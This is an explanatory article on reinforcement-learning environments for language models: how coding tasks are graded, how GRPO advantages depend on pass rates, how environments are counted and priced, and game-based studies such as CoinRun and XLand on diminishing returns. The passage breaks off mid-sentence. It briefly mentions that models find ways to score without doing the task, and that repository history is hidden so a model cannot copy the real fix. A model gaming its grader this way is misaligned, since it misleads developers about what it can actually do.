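# How many environments reinforcement-learning post-training needs, and whether adding more has diminishing returns

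## What is an RL environment, and how does a model learn from one?

Large language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then train them further, and one way is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. RL post-training is this process applied to a pretrained language model, and an environment is the setting in which the model attempts tasks.

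Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. They trace the current wave of RL environments to o1, a model that OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Developers have since added imitation websites, spreadsheets and office software, and a small industry now builds environments for these developers. How many environments a model needs depends on what it can learn from each one and on what counts as an environment, which people define quite differently.

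### A coding task from prompt to weight update

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) describe a cheap way to produce bugs in open-source Python libraries in bulk. They install a library in a container, an isolated package of files and software that behaves like a small separate computer, and check that most of the library's existing tests pass. Then they damage the code, for example by having a language model rewrite a function or by using a script to remove a loop or change an operator. They keep the bug if it makes at least one passing test fail, and a language model then writes a bug report. They used the resulting bug-fixing tasks for imitation, training a smaller model on a stronger model's successful attempts, but the same code, report and tests can also be used for RL.

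The bug report is the prompt. The model replies with text, and a surrounding program (the harness) interprets part of it as a command, such as searching for a function name, opening a file, replacing some lines or running the tests. Each command returns output, which the model reads before it issues the next one. Some commands change the files, so the state of the container depends partly on what the model has already done, and a careless edit at the third command can cause problems at the fifteenth.

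When the model stops or reaches a step limit, the grader runs, which here is a set of tests. The reward is 1 if the tests that the bug broke now pass and the tests that passed all along still pass, and 0 otherwise. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), which turns proposed code changes from public repositories into tasks, stores both groups of tests in each task's record, along with the repository's name and the address of the container image. The record also includes commands that remove the repository's later history before the model starts, because otherwise the model could look up the real fix.

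*LEGO-RL* (2026) describes the rest of the loop. Each attempt runs in a fresh sandbox, so edits from one attempt don't carry over to another. Finished attempts and their rewards go into a buffer, and a trainer uses them to compute a weight update. The new weights go back to the servers that run the model, and the slightly changed model makes the next round of attempts.

In this example, the environment is the container with its repository, the commands available to the model, and the rules for how those commands change the files. The task is the bug report together with its grader, which many papers call a verifier. An attempt, also called a rollout or trajectory, is one complete session from prompt to final state. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function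 that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a rule for what the model observes. Observations differ from states because the model sees the output of its commands and never the whole disk. This definition puts the reward inside the environment, whereas Barber and Denain attach the grader to the task, and the difference matters when counting environments.

### What a group of attempts teaches

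A reward of 1 means little by itself. On a task that the model always solves it carries no news, and on one that it solves one time in fifty it marks something worth repeating. Training algorithms therefore compare each reward with a baseline, roughly the score to expect, and the difference, called the advantage, decides how hard to push. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the standard method, takes its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the average of the group serves as the baseline. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

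*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If the model tries to fix the bug eight times and succeeds once, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure has one of about −0.38. With four successes in eight, the advantages would be +1 and −1, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. The basic version of the method applies an attempt's advantage to every word fragment in it. The update therefore reinforces the pointless commands in a successful session along with the edit that fixed the bug, and training needs many groups of attempts to distinguish the two.

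If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the attempts don't change the model's weights and the computing time spent on them is wasted. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes one exception, when the training objective also penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. That penalty still changes the weights, but it carries no information about which attempt was better.

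The pass rate *p* is the share of the model's attempts at the task that succeed. If rewards are 0 or 1 and a group has *G* independent attempts, the probability that they all get the same reward is *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*.

| Pass rate | Uniform groups, 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 72% | 27% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | practically none |
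| 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 98% | 85% | 72% | 27% |

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of eight, *DAPO* (2025) uses groups of 16, and DeepSeekMath uses groups of 64.

The arithmetic helps explain a rule of thumb in the industry. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want tasks that the model already solves about 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2%, a group of eight contains no success 85% of the time, a group of 64 contains none 27% of the time, and a group of 128 contains none about 8% of the time. A floor that low suits a developer who can run large groups, but with groups of eight, most attempts at such a task are wasted. The floor also guards against broken tasks, because one success shows that the task is solvable, while a pass rate of zero may mean that it is not. One interviewee suggested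 retiring a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Avoiding groups that are all successes or all failures can't be the only reason, since at 70% only about 6% of groups of eight are like that. Presumably harder tasks are also a better use of the attempts.

These probabilities apply to each task separately, and an average over a pool of tasks can hide them. If the model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, the average pass rate of 50% looks good, but the model learns nothing from the pool.

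DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards uniform groups and samples more tasks until the batch contains only mixed ones. Adding this step, the last in a series of changes, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 42 to 50. The discarded attempts still use compute. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that a task with pass rate *p* needs an expected 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1 attempts to produce at least one success and one failure. That is 3 attempts at a pass rate of 50%, about 10 at 10% and about 50 at 2%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that, with a fixed group size, the filter nearly always discards the hardest tasks, which biases training towards tasks of medium difficulty. It therefore makes more attempts at tasks with low pass rates.

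In *EnvSched*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which tasks would give mixed rewards before the model attempted them. They filled half of each batch with such tasks and the other half with environments and tasks that training had so far neglected. After 40 training steps, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way had a higher average score on three tool-use benchmarks than one trained on randomly selected tasks reached at any point in 120 steps. In their ablations, neither half of the scheme was enough on its own, so mixed rewards don't explain the whole gain.

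Some algorithms, such as PPO, do not need groups, and the method in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* makes only one attempt per task. These algorithms still have the same problem, because a failure has an advantage of zero whenever the baseline correctly predicts that failure is certain.

The supply of useful tasks also shrinks as the model learns. During DAPO's training, the model solved a growing share of tasks on every attempt, so a fixed pool of tasks yielded fewer mixed groups. This is the clearest reason to want more training material, but the material needed is tasks of suitable difficulty, which a developer can often get from an environment it already has.

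### What counts as one environment

Some researchers count a repository with 100 bugs, each with its own report and tests, as one environment, and others count it as 100. The SWE-smith collection holds about 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories, with nearly 400 per repository on average and 2,277 for the data-analysis library pandas. All tasks from one repository share a container, so SWE-smith has 128 environments by that count. SWE-bench, the benchmark that most of this work follows, builds a separate container image for each task, which would give SWE-smith about 50,000 environments. Yang, Lieret and colleagues estimate that separate images would take 50 to 150 terabytes of storage, compared with 295 gigabytes for their shared containers. *SWE-Next* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, reusing one environment for versions of a repository that are close together in time.

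Barber and Denain distinguish environments from tasks, but note that the boundary is fuzzy. An imitation of Excel might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one, because preparing a repository is relatively cheap. They add that some people use "environment" for a single container with one task, and others for a whole collection of containers. In discussions of AI progress, the word sometimes means each distinct task with its own objective and tests, even if the setup is identical. The number of environments in this last sense depends on which tasks count as distinct. Any developer can generate endless primary-school sums, but a model that gets them all right learns nothing from another one.

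A formal definition does not settle the matter either. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as an input template, a problem generator and a verifier. In its sorting environment, the template is a request to sort a list of numbers in ascending order, the generator draws a random list whose length grows with a difficulty setting, and the verifier compares the model's answer with the output of a sorting program. In the Sudoku environment, the generator blanks out cells of a completed grid, and the verifier checks the answer against the rules of Sudoku, since a puzzle may have several valid solutions. Each of these is one environment with an unlimited supply of tasks, and the suite contains 400 environments. The model has no tools in them and works out each problem in text, so they have hardly any of the changing state found in the coding example.

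He and colleagues group existing methods by what each mainly increases the number of. They classify RLVE as task synthesis, meaning that it mainly makes more tasks, although the RLVE paper presents it as 400 environments.

Their own scheme distinguishes three levels of variation. New content means a different problem in the same setting, such as a new GitHub issue on the same repository with the same test setup. They count this as a task, not an environment. New structure keeps the repository but changes the tools, the format of the state, the rules by which actions take effect, or the interface to the grader. For example, the model might edit a file by line range in one variant and have to write out the whole file in another. A new world is a different repository, app or website with its own state. He and colleagues measure the smallest returns from new content and the largest from new worlds.

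He and colleagues compute a signature from the four structural features and merge any setups whose signatures match. For coding, this reduced 1,024 generated setups to 128 distinct environments. Those 128 rest on only 11 repositories, from a dataset with about 2,400 issues, so the same training material can be counted as 11 repositories, 128 environments or about 2,400 issues. The count of environments depends most on convention, because a test runner that reports its results in another format is enough to create a new environment, even if the underlying code is unchanged. He and colleagues say that the signature is for removing duplicates and does not certify a new world.

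The number of environments running at once is separate from the number of distinct environments, because every attempt needs its own copy. In the experiments of Yang, Bai and colleagues, each training step makes eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, or 512 sessions. Over 200 steps, that comes to 102,400 sessions, all from 51 environments and 2,550 tasks.

Developers often report how many environment instances they run. The announcement of Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from Alibaba, describes a system that can run "20,000 independent environments in parallel", as quoted on Simon Willison's weblog. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a capacity of tens of thousands of concurrent sandboxes, and *Sandman* (2026), on a sandbox service for RL in production, reports millions of sandbox creations. None of these figures is the number of different environments. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports that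 it can run over 10,000 sandboxes at a time and has over 25,000 container images to run in them. Even the number of images is an uncertain guide to the number of different environments, since some datasets build a new image for every task in the same repository.

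## How many environments do developers use, and what do they cost?

The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that it generated "over 1,800 distinct environments and 85,000 complex prompts" for RL. The prompts train the model to act as an agent, working through a job in several steps with tools. DeepSeek's breakdown of the prompts by kind shows how much both totals depend on how environments and prompts are counted.

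### What developers have counted

The table shows DeepSeek's breakdown alongside figures for two other models. The figure for Alibaba's Qwen3 comes from *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025), an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Model | Date | Stated number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, coding | December 2025 | 24,667 tasks | GitHub issues, each with runnable code and tests |
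| DeepSeek-V3.2, search | December 2025 | 50,275 tasks | Questions to answer with a web search tool |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, code interpreter | December 2025 | 5,908 tasks | Problems in maths, logic and data science to solve by running code in a notebook |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, general | December 2025 | 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments | Synthetic databases with tools made for them |
| Qwen3, one stage of RL | By June 2025 | Under 4,000 | Pairs of questions and answers |
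| Kimi-Dev | 2025 | Over 25,000 | Container images for coding tasks |

DeepSeek's four rows add up to 85,267 tasks. The 1,800 environments are only those in the general row, which has about 5% of the tasks. DeepSeek also describes building "tens of thousands" of coding environments, one for each issue, which would bring the total to about 26,500 environments. The search questions make up 59% of the tasks and rely on the same kind of search tool, so He and colleagues would probably class them as new content within a single environment.

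These are also only the agent tasks. DeepSeek first used RL to train separate specialist models in six domains, including mathematics and competitive programming. The specialists then produced training examples for the final model, which was then trained with more RL on a mixture of domains. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar first stage but a different way of merging the specialists, in which the final model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to them. The final model can benefit from environments that only a specialist trained in, so the number of environments used depends on whether those are counted.

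The Qwen3 figure covers only the stage that taught the model to reason. Alibaba required those pairs to be new to the model, as hard as possible while still within its ability, and spread over many subjects. A later stage covered more than 20 domains. Alibaba did not publish the number of samples for that stage, but Patel and Kourabi believe the number was much larger than 4,000.

Most of what outsiders know about the American developers comes from their suppliers or from people who talk to those suppliers. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that OpenAI bought replicas of hundreds of websites to train ChatGPT Agent, which operates a browser. They believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer, while OpenAI buys from fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. Google DeepMind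 buys in a less centralized way. Its individual research teams choose what they need, mostly for coding and computer use. These details don't give a total for any of the three developers.

### How people and models build them

Coding environments are in the highest demand, according to Kourabi and Patel, and much of the work of building them is now automated. DeepSeek collected millions of GitHub issues, each paired with the code change that resolved it, and filtered the pairs using fixed rules and a language model. An agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 then installed the software for each remaining pair and ran its tests. DeepSeek kept a pair only if the tests confirmed that the code change fixed the issue and broke nothing else.

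Most candidates never become usable tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that SWE-rebench, a public collection of Python tasks, started with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 repositories and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, under 5% of the total. SWE-smith avoids this problem by planting bugs in working repositories, each of which can then supply hundreds of tasks. Kourabi and Patel expect that the leading developers use both methods on the same repositories.

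Any developer can mine public code, so companies now pay for private code. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring failed start-ups just for their repositories. ChinaTalk's November 2026 investigation, *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, describes data companies spending heavily on businesses' repositories. The history of such a repository contains real bugs and the engineers' fixes, which together are most of what a coding task needs.

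Suppliers build environments for office work and shopping by copying existing software. Programmers, often overseas, rebuild the interface of a site such as DoorDash, and the model practises on the copy. Some companies have since copied Slack, Salesforce and Gmail. The start-up HUD instead sells tools for putting existing software in a container, together with a layer that lists the actions the model can take. When the model sends a command to click at certain coordinates, this layer performs the click and returns what the program then displays.

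A developer can also combine several copies in one environment. If the environment has a chat program, a browser and a code editor, a simulated colleague can message the model halfway through a job to ask for a different feature. Bespoke Labs builds imitation companies this way, with codebases, support tickets, email and chat threads, and had raised $40 million by July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

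A language model generated DeepSeek's 1,827 general environments with very little human labour. Given a category of task, such as planning a trip, an agent gathers relevant data from the internet, stores it in a database and writes tools for querying it. It then writes a simple task, along with one program to solve it and another to check the solution. The solving program may use only the tools and ordinary logic, so it can't read the answer directly from the database. If its answer fails the check, the agent rewrites either program until the answer passes. The agent then repeatedly makes the task harder, adding tools when the existing ones no longer suffice.

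In one of the resulting tasks, the model must plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, and the limits are looser for cheaper hotels. The model has to search a huge number of combinations, but a short program can check any finished plan.

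The agent produced thousands of such environments. DeepSeek then had its model try each task 100 times and kept the tasks that it solved at least once. That cutoff is close to the minimum pass rate that Barber and Denain's interviewees described. A task that the model solves 1% of the time has a 63% chance of being kept, and one that it solves 2% of the time has an 87% chance. On a random sample of 50 of the remaining tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model solved 12%, and the best of the other developers' models solved 62%. The tasks were therefore hard enough to train on, though being difficult doesn't mean that they closely resemble real work.

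Human experts still do much of the work when a program can't tell whether the result is good. A supplier might build a copy of PowerPoint and hire management consultants to write the rubric, a list of criteria that another model uses to grade the slides. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), another SemiAnalysis article, describes a growing trade in recordings of people doing their ordinary jobs. An expert asked to invent a difficult spreadsheet task often comes up with something contrived, whereas a recording captures real work. It also shows the final state of the software, which a grader can check for. With thousands of recordings of roughly the same job, a language model can draft most of the rubric, and a person then reviews it and decides how much each criterion should count.

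Meta has started recording its employees' screens and keystrokes for this purpose. In late May 2026 it also announced a unit in which about 3,000 engineers would make tasks and environments full time. Mechanize, a start-up that sells coding environments, expects each of its engineers to produce one good task a week. At that pace, Meta's engineers would make about 150,000 tasks a year, though nobody outside Meta knows whether they work at Mechanize's pace or to its standard.

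A task takes an engineer a week partly because models have become hard to challenge. The engineer can only find out how difficult a task is for a model by having the model attempt it many times, and then has to adjust the task and test it again. The grader also takes several rounds, because models find ways to score without doing the task.

Both sellers and researchers told Barber and Denain that quality control is the main difficulty in expanding production. Finding experts is fairly easy, they said, but someone has to supervise them, check their work and make sure they aren't handing it to a language model. One founder said this limits the company's revenue more than anything else. A researcher at an AI developer complained in particular about copied websites, many of them coded so badly by a language model that they are useless for training. Sellers have a commercial reason to stress quality,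 since it distinguishes them from cheaper rivals, but this researcher did not.

### What a task costs

The best evidence on prices comes from interviews that Barber and Denain published in early 2026. They spoke to nine people by phone or video, heard from nine more in writing, and had four others check the results. They quote most of the interviewees anonymously. The sample is small and includes many sellers, but a seller and a researcher at a newer developer gave the same range for the price of a task.

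SemiAnalysis published higher prices in July 2026. The highest price comes from 许 (Xu), in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, an AI-assisted Chinese translation of one of the firm's podcasts, with a summary by a financial news site.

| Item | Price | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Typical task | $200–$2,000 | A seller and a researcher at a newer developer, in Barber and Denain |
| Very complex software task | About $20,000, rarely | Interviewees in Barber and Denain, one of them a seller |
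| Decent coding task, July 2026 | Over $5,000 | Kan and colleagues |
| Top coding task, July 2026 | Over $10,000 | SemiAnalysis podcast, in 许 |
| Website replica | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality replica of a product like Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee in Barber and Denain |
| Contract | $300,000–$500,000 | A researcher at a newer developer, in Barber and Denain |
| Contract, per quarter | Often $1 million or more | A seller, in Barber and Denain |
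| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the ordinary price | Two sellers, in Barber and Denain |

The table's lower price range covers tasks of every kind, while the higher prices are for coding tasks good enough for the strongest models, so the difference doesn't show that tasks became several times more expensive within half a year. The two July figures come from the same firm, so they aren't independent evidence. Engineers' salaries provide a rough check on them. Kan and colleagues say that Mechanize pays its engineers more than $400,000 a year, which at one good task a week comes to about $8,000 in salary per task. A price above $5,000 is therefore believable for this kind of work, and Mechanize would need to charge considerably more than that to make a profit.

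Website replicas cost less in total than the tasks. At $20,000 each, 500 replicas would cost $10 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models. Tasks typically cost $200 to $2,000 each, so a contract for $300,000 to $500,000 buys between 150 and 2,500 of them. At those prices, DeepSeek's 85,000 tasks would cost between $17 million and $170 million, but DeepSeek avoided most of that cost by extracting its prompts from the internet or having models write them.

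Without an exclusive contract, a seller can supply the same environment to several rivals at almost no extra cost. It has a strong incentive to do so, since an environment loses value as models get better at its tasks. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese developers buy products that Anthropic and OpenAI have already bought, which saves them from testing poor ones. Even under an exclusive contract, a seller can use what it learned to build something similar for the next customer with fewer mistakes.

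Buyers have also changed what they ask for. Barber and Denain's interviewees now see rapid growth in enterprise workflows, such as filing an expense report, updating customer records or building a spreadsheet. One seller expected demand for these to "explode" during 2026, and another interviewee thought mathematics might be shrinking. Several wanted longer tasks across multiple programs. The shift should raise costs, because filing an expense report requires a working imitation of the company's software, while a mathematics problem needs hardly any environment.

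### How much developers spend in total

The best-known figure comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* and Barber and Denain both later cited this report, but neither adds evidence that Anthropic spent that much.

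Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* gives a much lower estimate of Anthropic's spending on coding and computer use, on the order of tens of millions of dollars a year, and calls Anthropic the largest buyer in both. Wing VC is an investor in Bespoke Labs, but its stake in the market would more likely lead it to overestimate spending than to underestimate it. Both figures could be right if the estimate describes spending before the planned increase, or if much of the $1 billion was for other domains and for Anthropic's own staff.

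Most industry-wide estimates cover more than environments. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimates that each leading developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation, which includes labelling and writing training examples as well as environments. *Feeding the machine*, a magazine feature, warns that there are no good statistics, but reports a rough estimate from investors and insiders that spending on all kinds of training data exceeded $10 billion in 2025, with most of it coming from about five companies. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, since five companies spending $1 billion each would account for only half of $10 billion.

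The newest total also leaves unclear whether it covers only environments or data more broadly. In 许's summary of the July 2026 podcast, the leading developers' budgets for the year exceed $10 billion, but one passage calls this spending on "RL environment data" and another just "data". The sellers' revenues suggest the broader meaning. Kan and colleagues put Mercor, Surge and Handshake, the three largest, at over $1 billion a year each, and younger companies such as Fleet, Mechanize and AfterQuery at about $100 million each. Those revenues add up to at least a little over $3 billion, and the three largest also sell ordinary human-written and human-graded data. If environments alone cost $10 billion, in-house teams and other suppliers would have to account for a large share of the spending.

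Chinese developers spend less with American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* recounts a Forbes report that the six largest spend about $500 million a year. That figure comes from two entrepreneurs who heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, and it covers data labelling in general. The article also describes a guide in which Mercor says that its specialists wrote 1,928 tasks to post-train a large Qwen model, and that the model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16% to 27%. Mercor was reporting on its own product, and the results don't show that Alibaba, Qwen's developer, bought the tasks.

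RL has become a larger part of the sellers' business. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), an executive at Scale AI, a data supplier, said that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. But a developer that buys an environment may not use it for RL. Developers also use environments as benchmarks, or to collect successful attempts for a model to imitate. One start-up employee told Barber and Denain that requests for RL outnumbered those for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one, while a founder said that developers further behind prefer imitation because large-scale RL is hard to run. Sellers often don't find out how their customers use the environments.

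Computing costs far more than any of these purchases. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Its leaders had discussed spending $1 billion on environments over a whole year, about a tenth of that quarter's total. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, nearly six times as many as DeepSeek used. At the $5,000 per task that Kan and colleagues report for coding, it would buy 200,000.

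## What did earlier work on games and instruction tuning find about the number of training tasks?

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI used video games to measure how many tasks an agent must practise on before it can handle new ones. A program can easily generate as many levels of a game as an experiment needs, so the researchers could train one agent on 100 levels and another on 16,000, then test both on levels neither had played.

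### CoinRun and Procgen

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a platform game called CoinRun. The character starts at the left end of a level, and the only reward comes from collecting a single coin at the right end. Hitting an obstacle ends the attempt. Cobbe and colleagues call each level a training environment, but all levels share the same controls and rules, so by the definitions used for the coding example, CoinRun is one environment and each level is a task.

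The researchers trained eight agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and a ninth on an unlimited supply, so nearly every attempt it made was on a new level. All nine agents trained for 256 million time steps. The researchers ran the experiment with a small neural network and a deeper one, and repeated it five times with new sets of levels. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

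| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
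| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly every level they had trained on but only two thirds of the new ones. With 4,000, the gap between training and new levels was about 2 points for the deeper network and 12 points for the small one. The deeper network's gap almost disappeared at 16,000.

The returns clearly diminished. Going from 100 to 4,000 levels raised the deeper network's score on new levels by 29 points, while the next 12,000 levels added only 2, partly because the agent had almost no failures left to eliminate. As the training set doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 and again to 4,000, the failure rate fell from 15% to 9% to 4%, so each doubling still removed about half of the remaining failures. The small network had more room to improve, and it improved less regularly. Each extra thousand levels added about 3 points to its score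 between 1,000 and 2,000 levels, 1.4 points between 2,000 and 8,000, and 0.4 points after that.

Every agent trained for the same amount of time, so agents with fewer levels repeated each one more often. The agent with unlimited levels played about 2 million, once each. At that rate, an agent with 100 levels played each one about 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels played each one about 125 times. Repeating 100 levels 20,000 times each didn't make up for the lack of variety.

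The number of levels needed depends on the agent's network and how it is trained. The deeper network did as well with 1,000 levels as the small one did with 8,000, and with 2,000 it scored higher than the small one did with an unlimited supply. Standard methods for reducing memorisation, such as covering random parts of the image or penalising large weights, also raised the score of an agent trained on only 500 levels.

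The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In a maze game, an agent trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of them and 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 training mazes. The agent could see only the small area around it and had to remember where it had been, though mazes look simpler than CoinRun. OpenAI's post announcing the results, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, suggested studying how the number of levels needed grows with a game's complexity.

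A third game, CoinRun-Platforms, scatters several coins over larger levels. The scores below are average rewards.

| Training levels | Training levels' score | New levels' score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

The gap between scores on training levels and new levels had closed by 25,600 training levels, but training on 16 times as many still raised the score on new levels by about a quarter. Closing the gap means the agent plays both equally well, which could still be badly. Each score is an average of only three runs, and neighbouring rows often differ by about as much as individual runs do, but the overall rise is much larger than that.

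Once there were more than about 1,600 training levels, adding more improved the agent's score even on the levels it trained on. In supervised learning, a larger training set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the difference to an implicit curriculum, in which levels vary in difficulty and an agent with more of them is more likely to learn skills on some levels that help it on others.

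*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to 16 games, together called Procgen, with 100 to 100,000 training levels per game. Agents overfitted small sets of levels in almost every game, and in some they needed as many as 10,000 levels to perform as well on new levels as on the training levels. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019) reports that in every game agents needed 500 to 1,000 levels before they could generalise to new ones at all.

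In a further test, the agents played levels in a fixed order, starting each attempt at the first level and advancing whenever they completed one. In most games they became good at the first several levels. Testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Reward can therefore rise during training through memorisation alone.

*DRED* (2024), which used 200 training levels per Procgen game, still describes significant differences between training and test scores in every game when agents are trained with standard algorithms such as PPO.

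Later work on language models is consistent with this. An extra CoinRun level resembles what He and colleagues call new content, which had the smallest returns of any kind of variation in their experiments. The Procgen study used 16 games but trained each agent on only one, so it doesn't show how much a new setting helps. A developer deciding whether to buy another environment would want to know whether training on 15 games improves performance on a sixteenth.

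### Hundreds of thousands of games in XLand

DeepMind's XLand came closer to that question by varying the objectives as well as the layouts. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand as a three-dimensional world of ramps, floors and movable objects. A program generates the landscape and places the objects and players in it. It also generates the game by giving each player a goal, which combines simple conditions such as "hold a purple sphere" or "be near a yellow pyramid" using "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the opponent, and the other's is to stay unseen.

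In DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), about 200 basic conditions can be combined to make more than 10³⁷ different two-player games. Each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million tasks (pairings of a game and a world). It trained for 200 billion steps, at 900 steps per attempt, so it attempted each task about 65 times on average.

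Stooke and colleagues tested the agents on 1,678 new combinations of world and game, each with seven different sets of other players. They excluded from training any game or world too similar to the test set. The best agent earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks, including every task humans could solve. On 90% of the tasks, it scored at least 82% of the estimated maximum, which the researchers based on their earlier agents. It also earned rewards in hand-made versions of capture the flag and hide and seek, which it had never played in training.

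This is good evidence that training on very many games can produce skills that carry over to new ones. But the new games used the same controls, physics and basic conditions as the old ones, so they were new combinations of familiar parts. The result also doesn't show how well an agent would have done if it had trained on 7,000 games instead of 700,000.

The large supply of tasks was also of little use without selection, because most XLand tasks are too easy or too hard for a given agent to learn from. Before using a task, the system had the agent attempt it ten times, and kept it only if the agent was likely to beat a player making random moves but unlikely to score highly. Early in training, agents without this selection earned rewards on considerably fewer tasks. When Stooke and colleagues also removed a technique that encouraged exploration, the agents learned nothing useful. Developers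 of language models have since adopted similar filters, such as the one DeepSeek applied to its general environments.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), a follow-up study, separated the effect of the number of tasks from that of their variety. One set of agents trained in thousands of different landscapes, and another trained in a single empty room with 5,000 starting arrangements of the objects, to make the number of tasks comparable. In the varied landscapes, performance kept improving as networks grew, but in the empty room it got worse beyond 42 million parameters. Results from He and colleagues on new worlds for language models are consistent with these findings.

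### Why more tasks favour a general rule

An agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels can succeed by recognising each level and repeating the moves that worked there, or by learning to judge when to jump over an obstacle. Both methods earn the coin, so the reward doesn't favour the second.

With enough levels, learning a general rule becomes the easiest way to earn the reward. Memorising 16,000 levels takes far more of the network's capacity than memorising 100, while a rule for jumping takes the same amount however many levels there are. Training also reinforces the general rule more often. A weight update that improves jumping is useful in nearly every attempt, while one that helps on only one level is useful in one attempt out of 100 with the small set and one out of 16,000 with the large set.

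The CoinRun-Platforms scores fit this account. As the training set grew from 100 to 1,600 levels, the agent's score on the training levels fell from 14.0 to 10.4, as expected if it was running out of capacity to memorise them. With more levels, the score rose again and became almost identical to the score on new levels, which suggests that the agent was now relying mostly on general skills.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, found a fairly sharp switch between the two solutions in a mathematical problem. They trained small transformers, the type of network used for language models, to predict an output from an input. In each task, a hidden set of eight numbers determines how inputs turn into outputs, and the network must infer the relation from up to 16 noisy examples. The researchers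 varied how many different hidden sets appeared in training.

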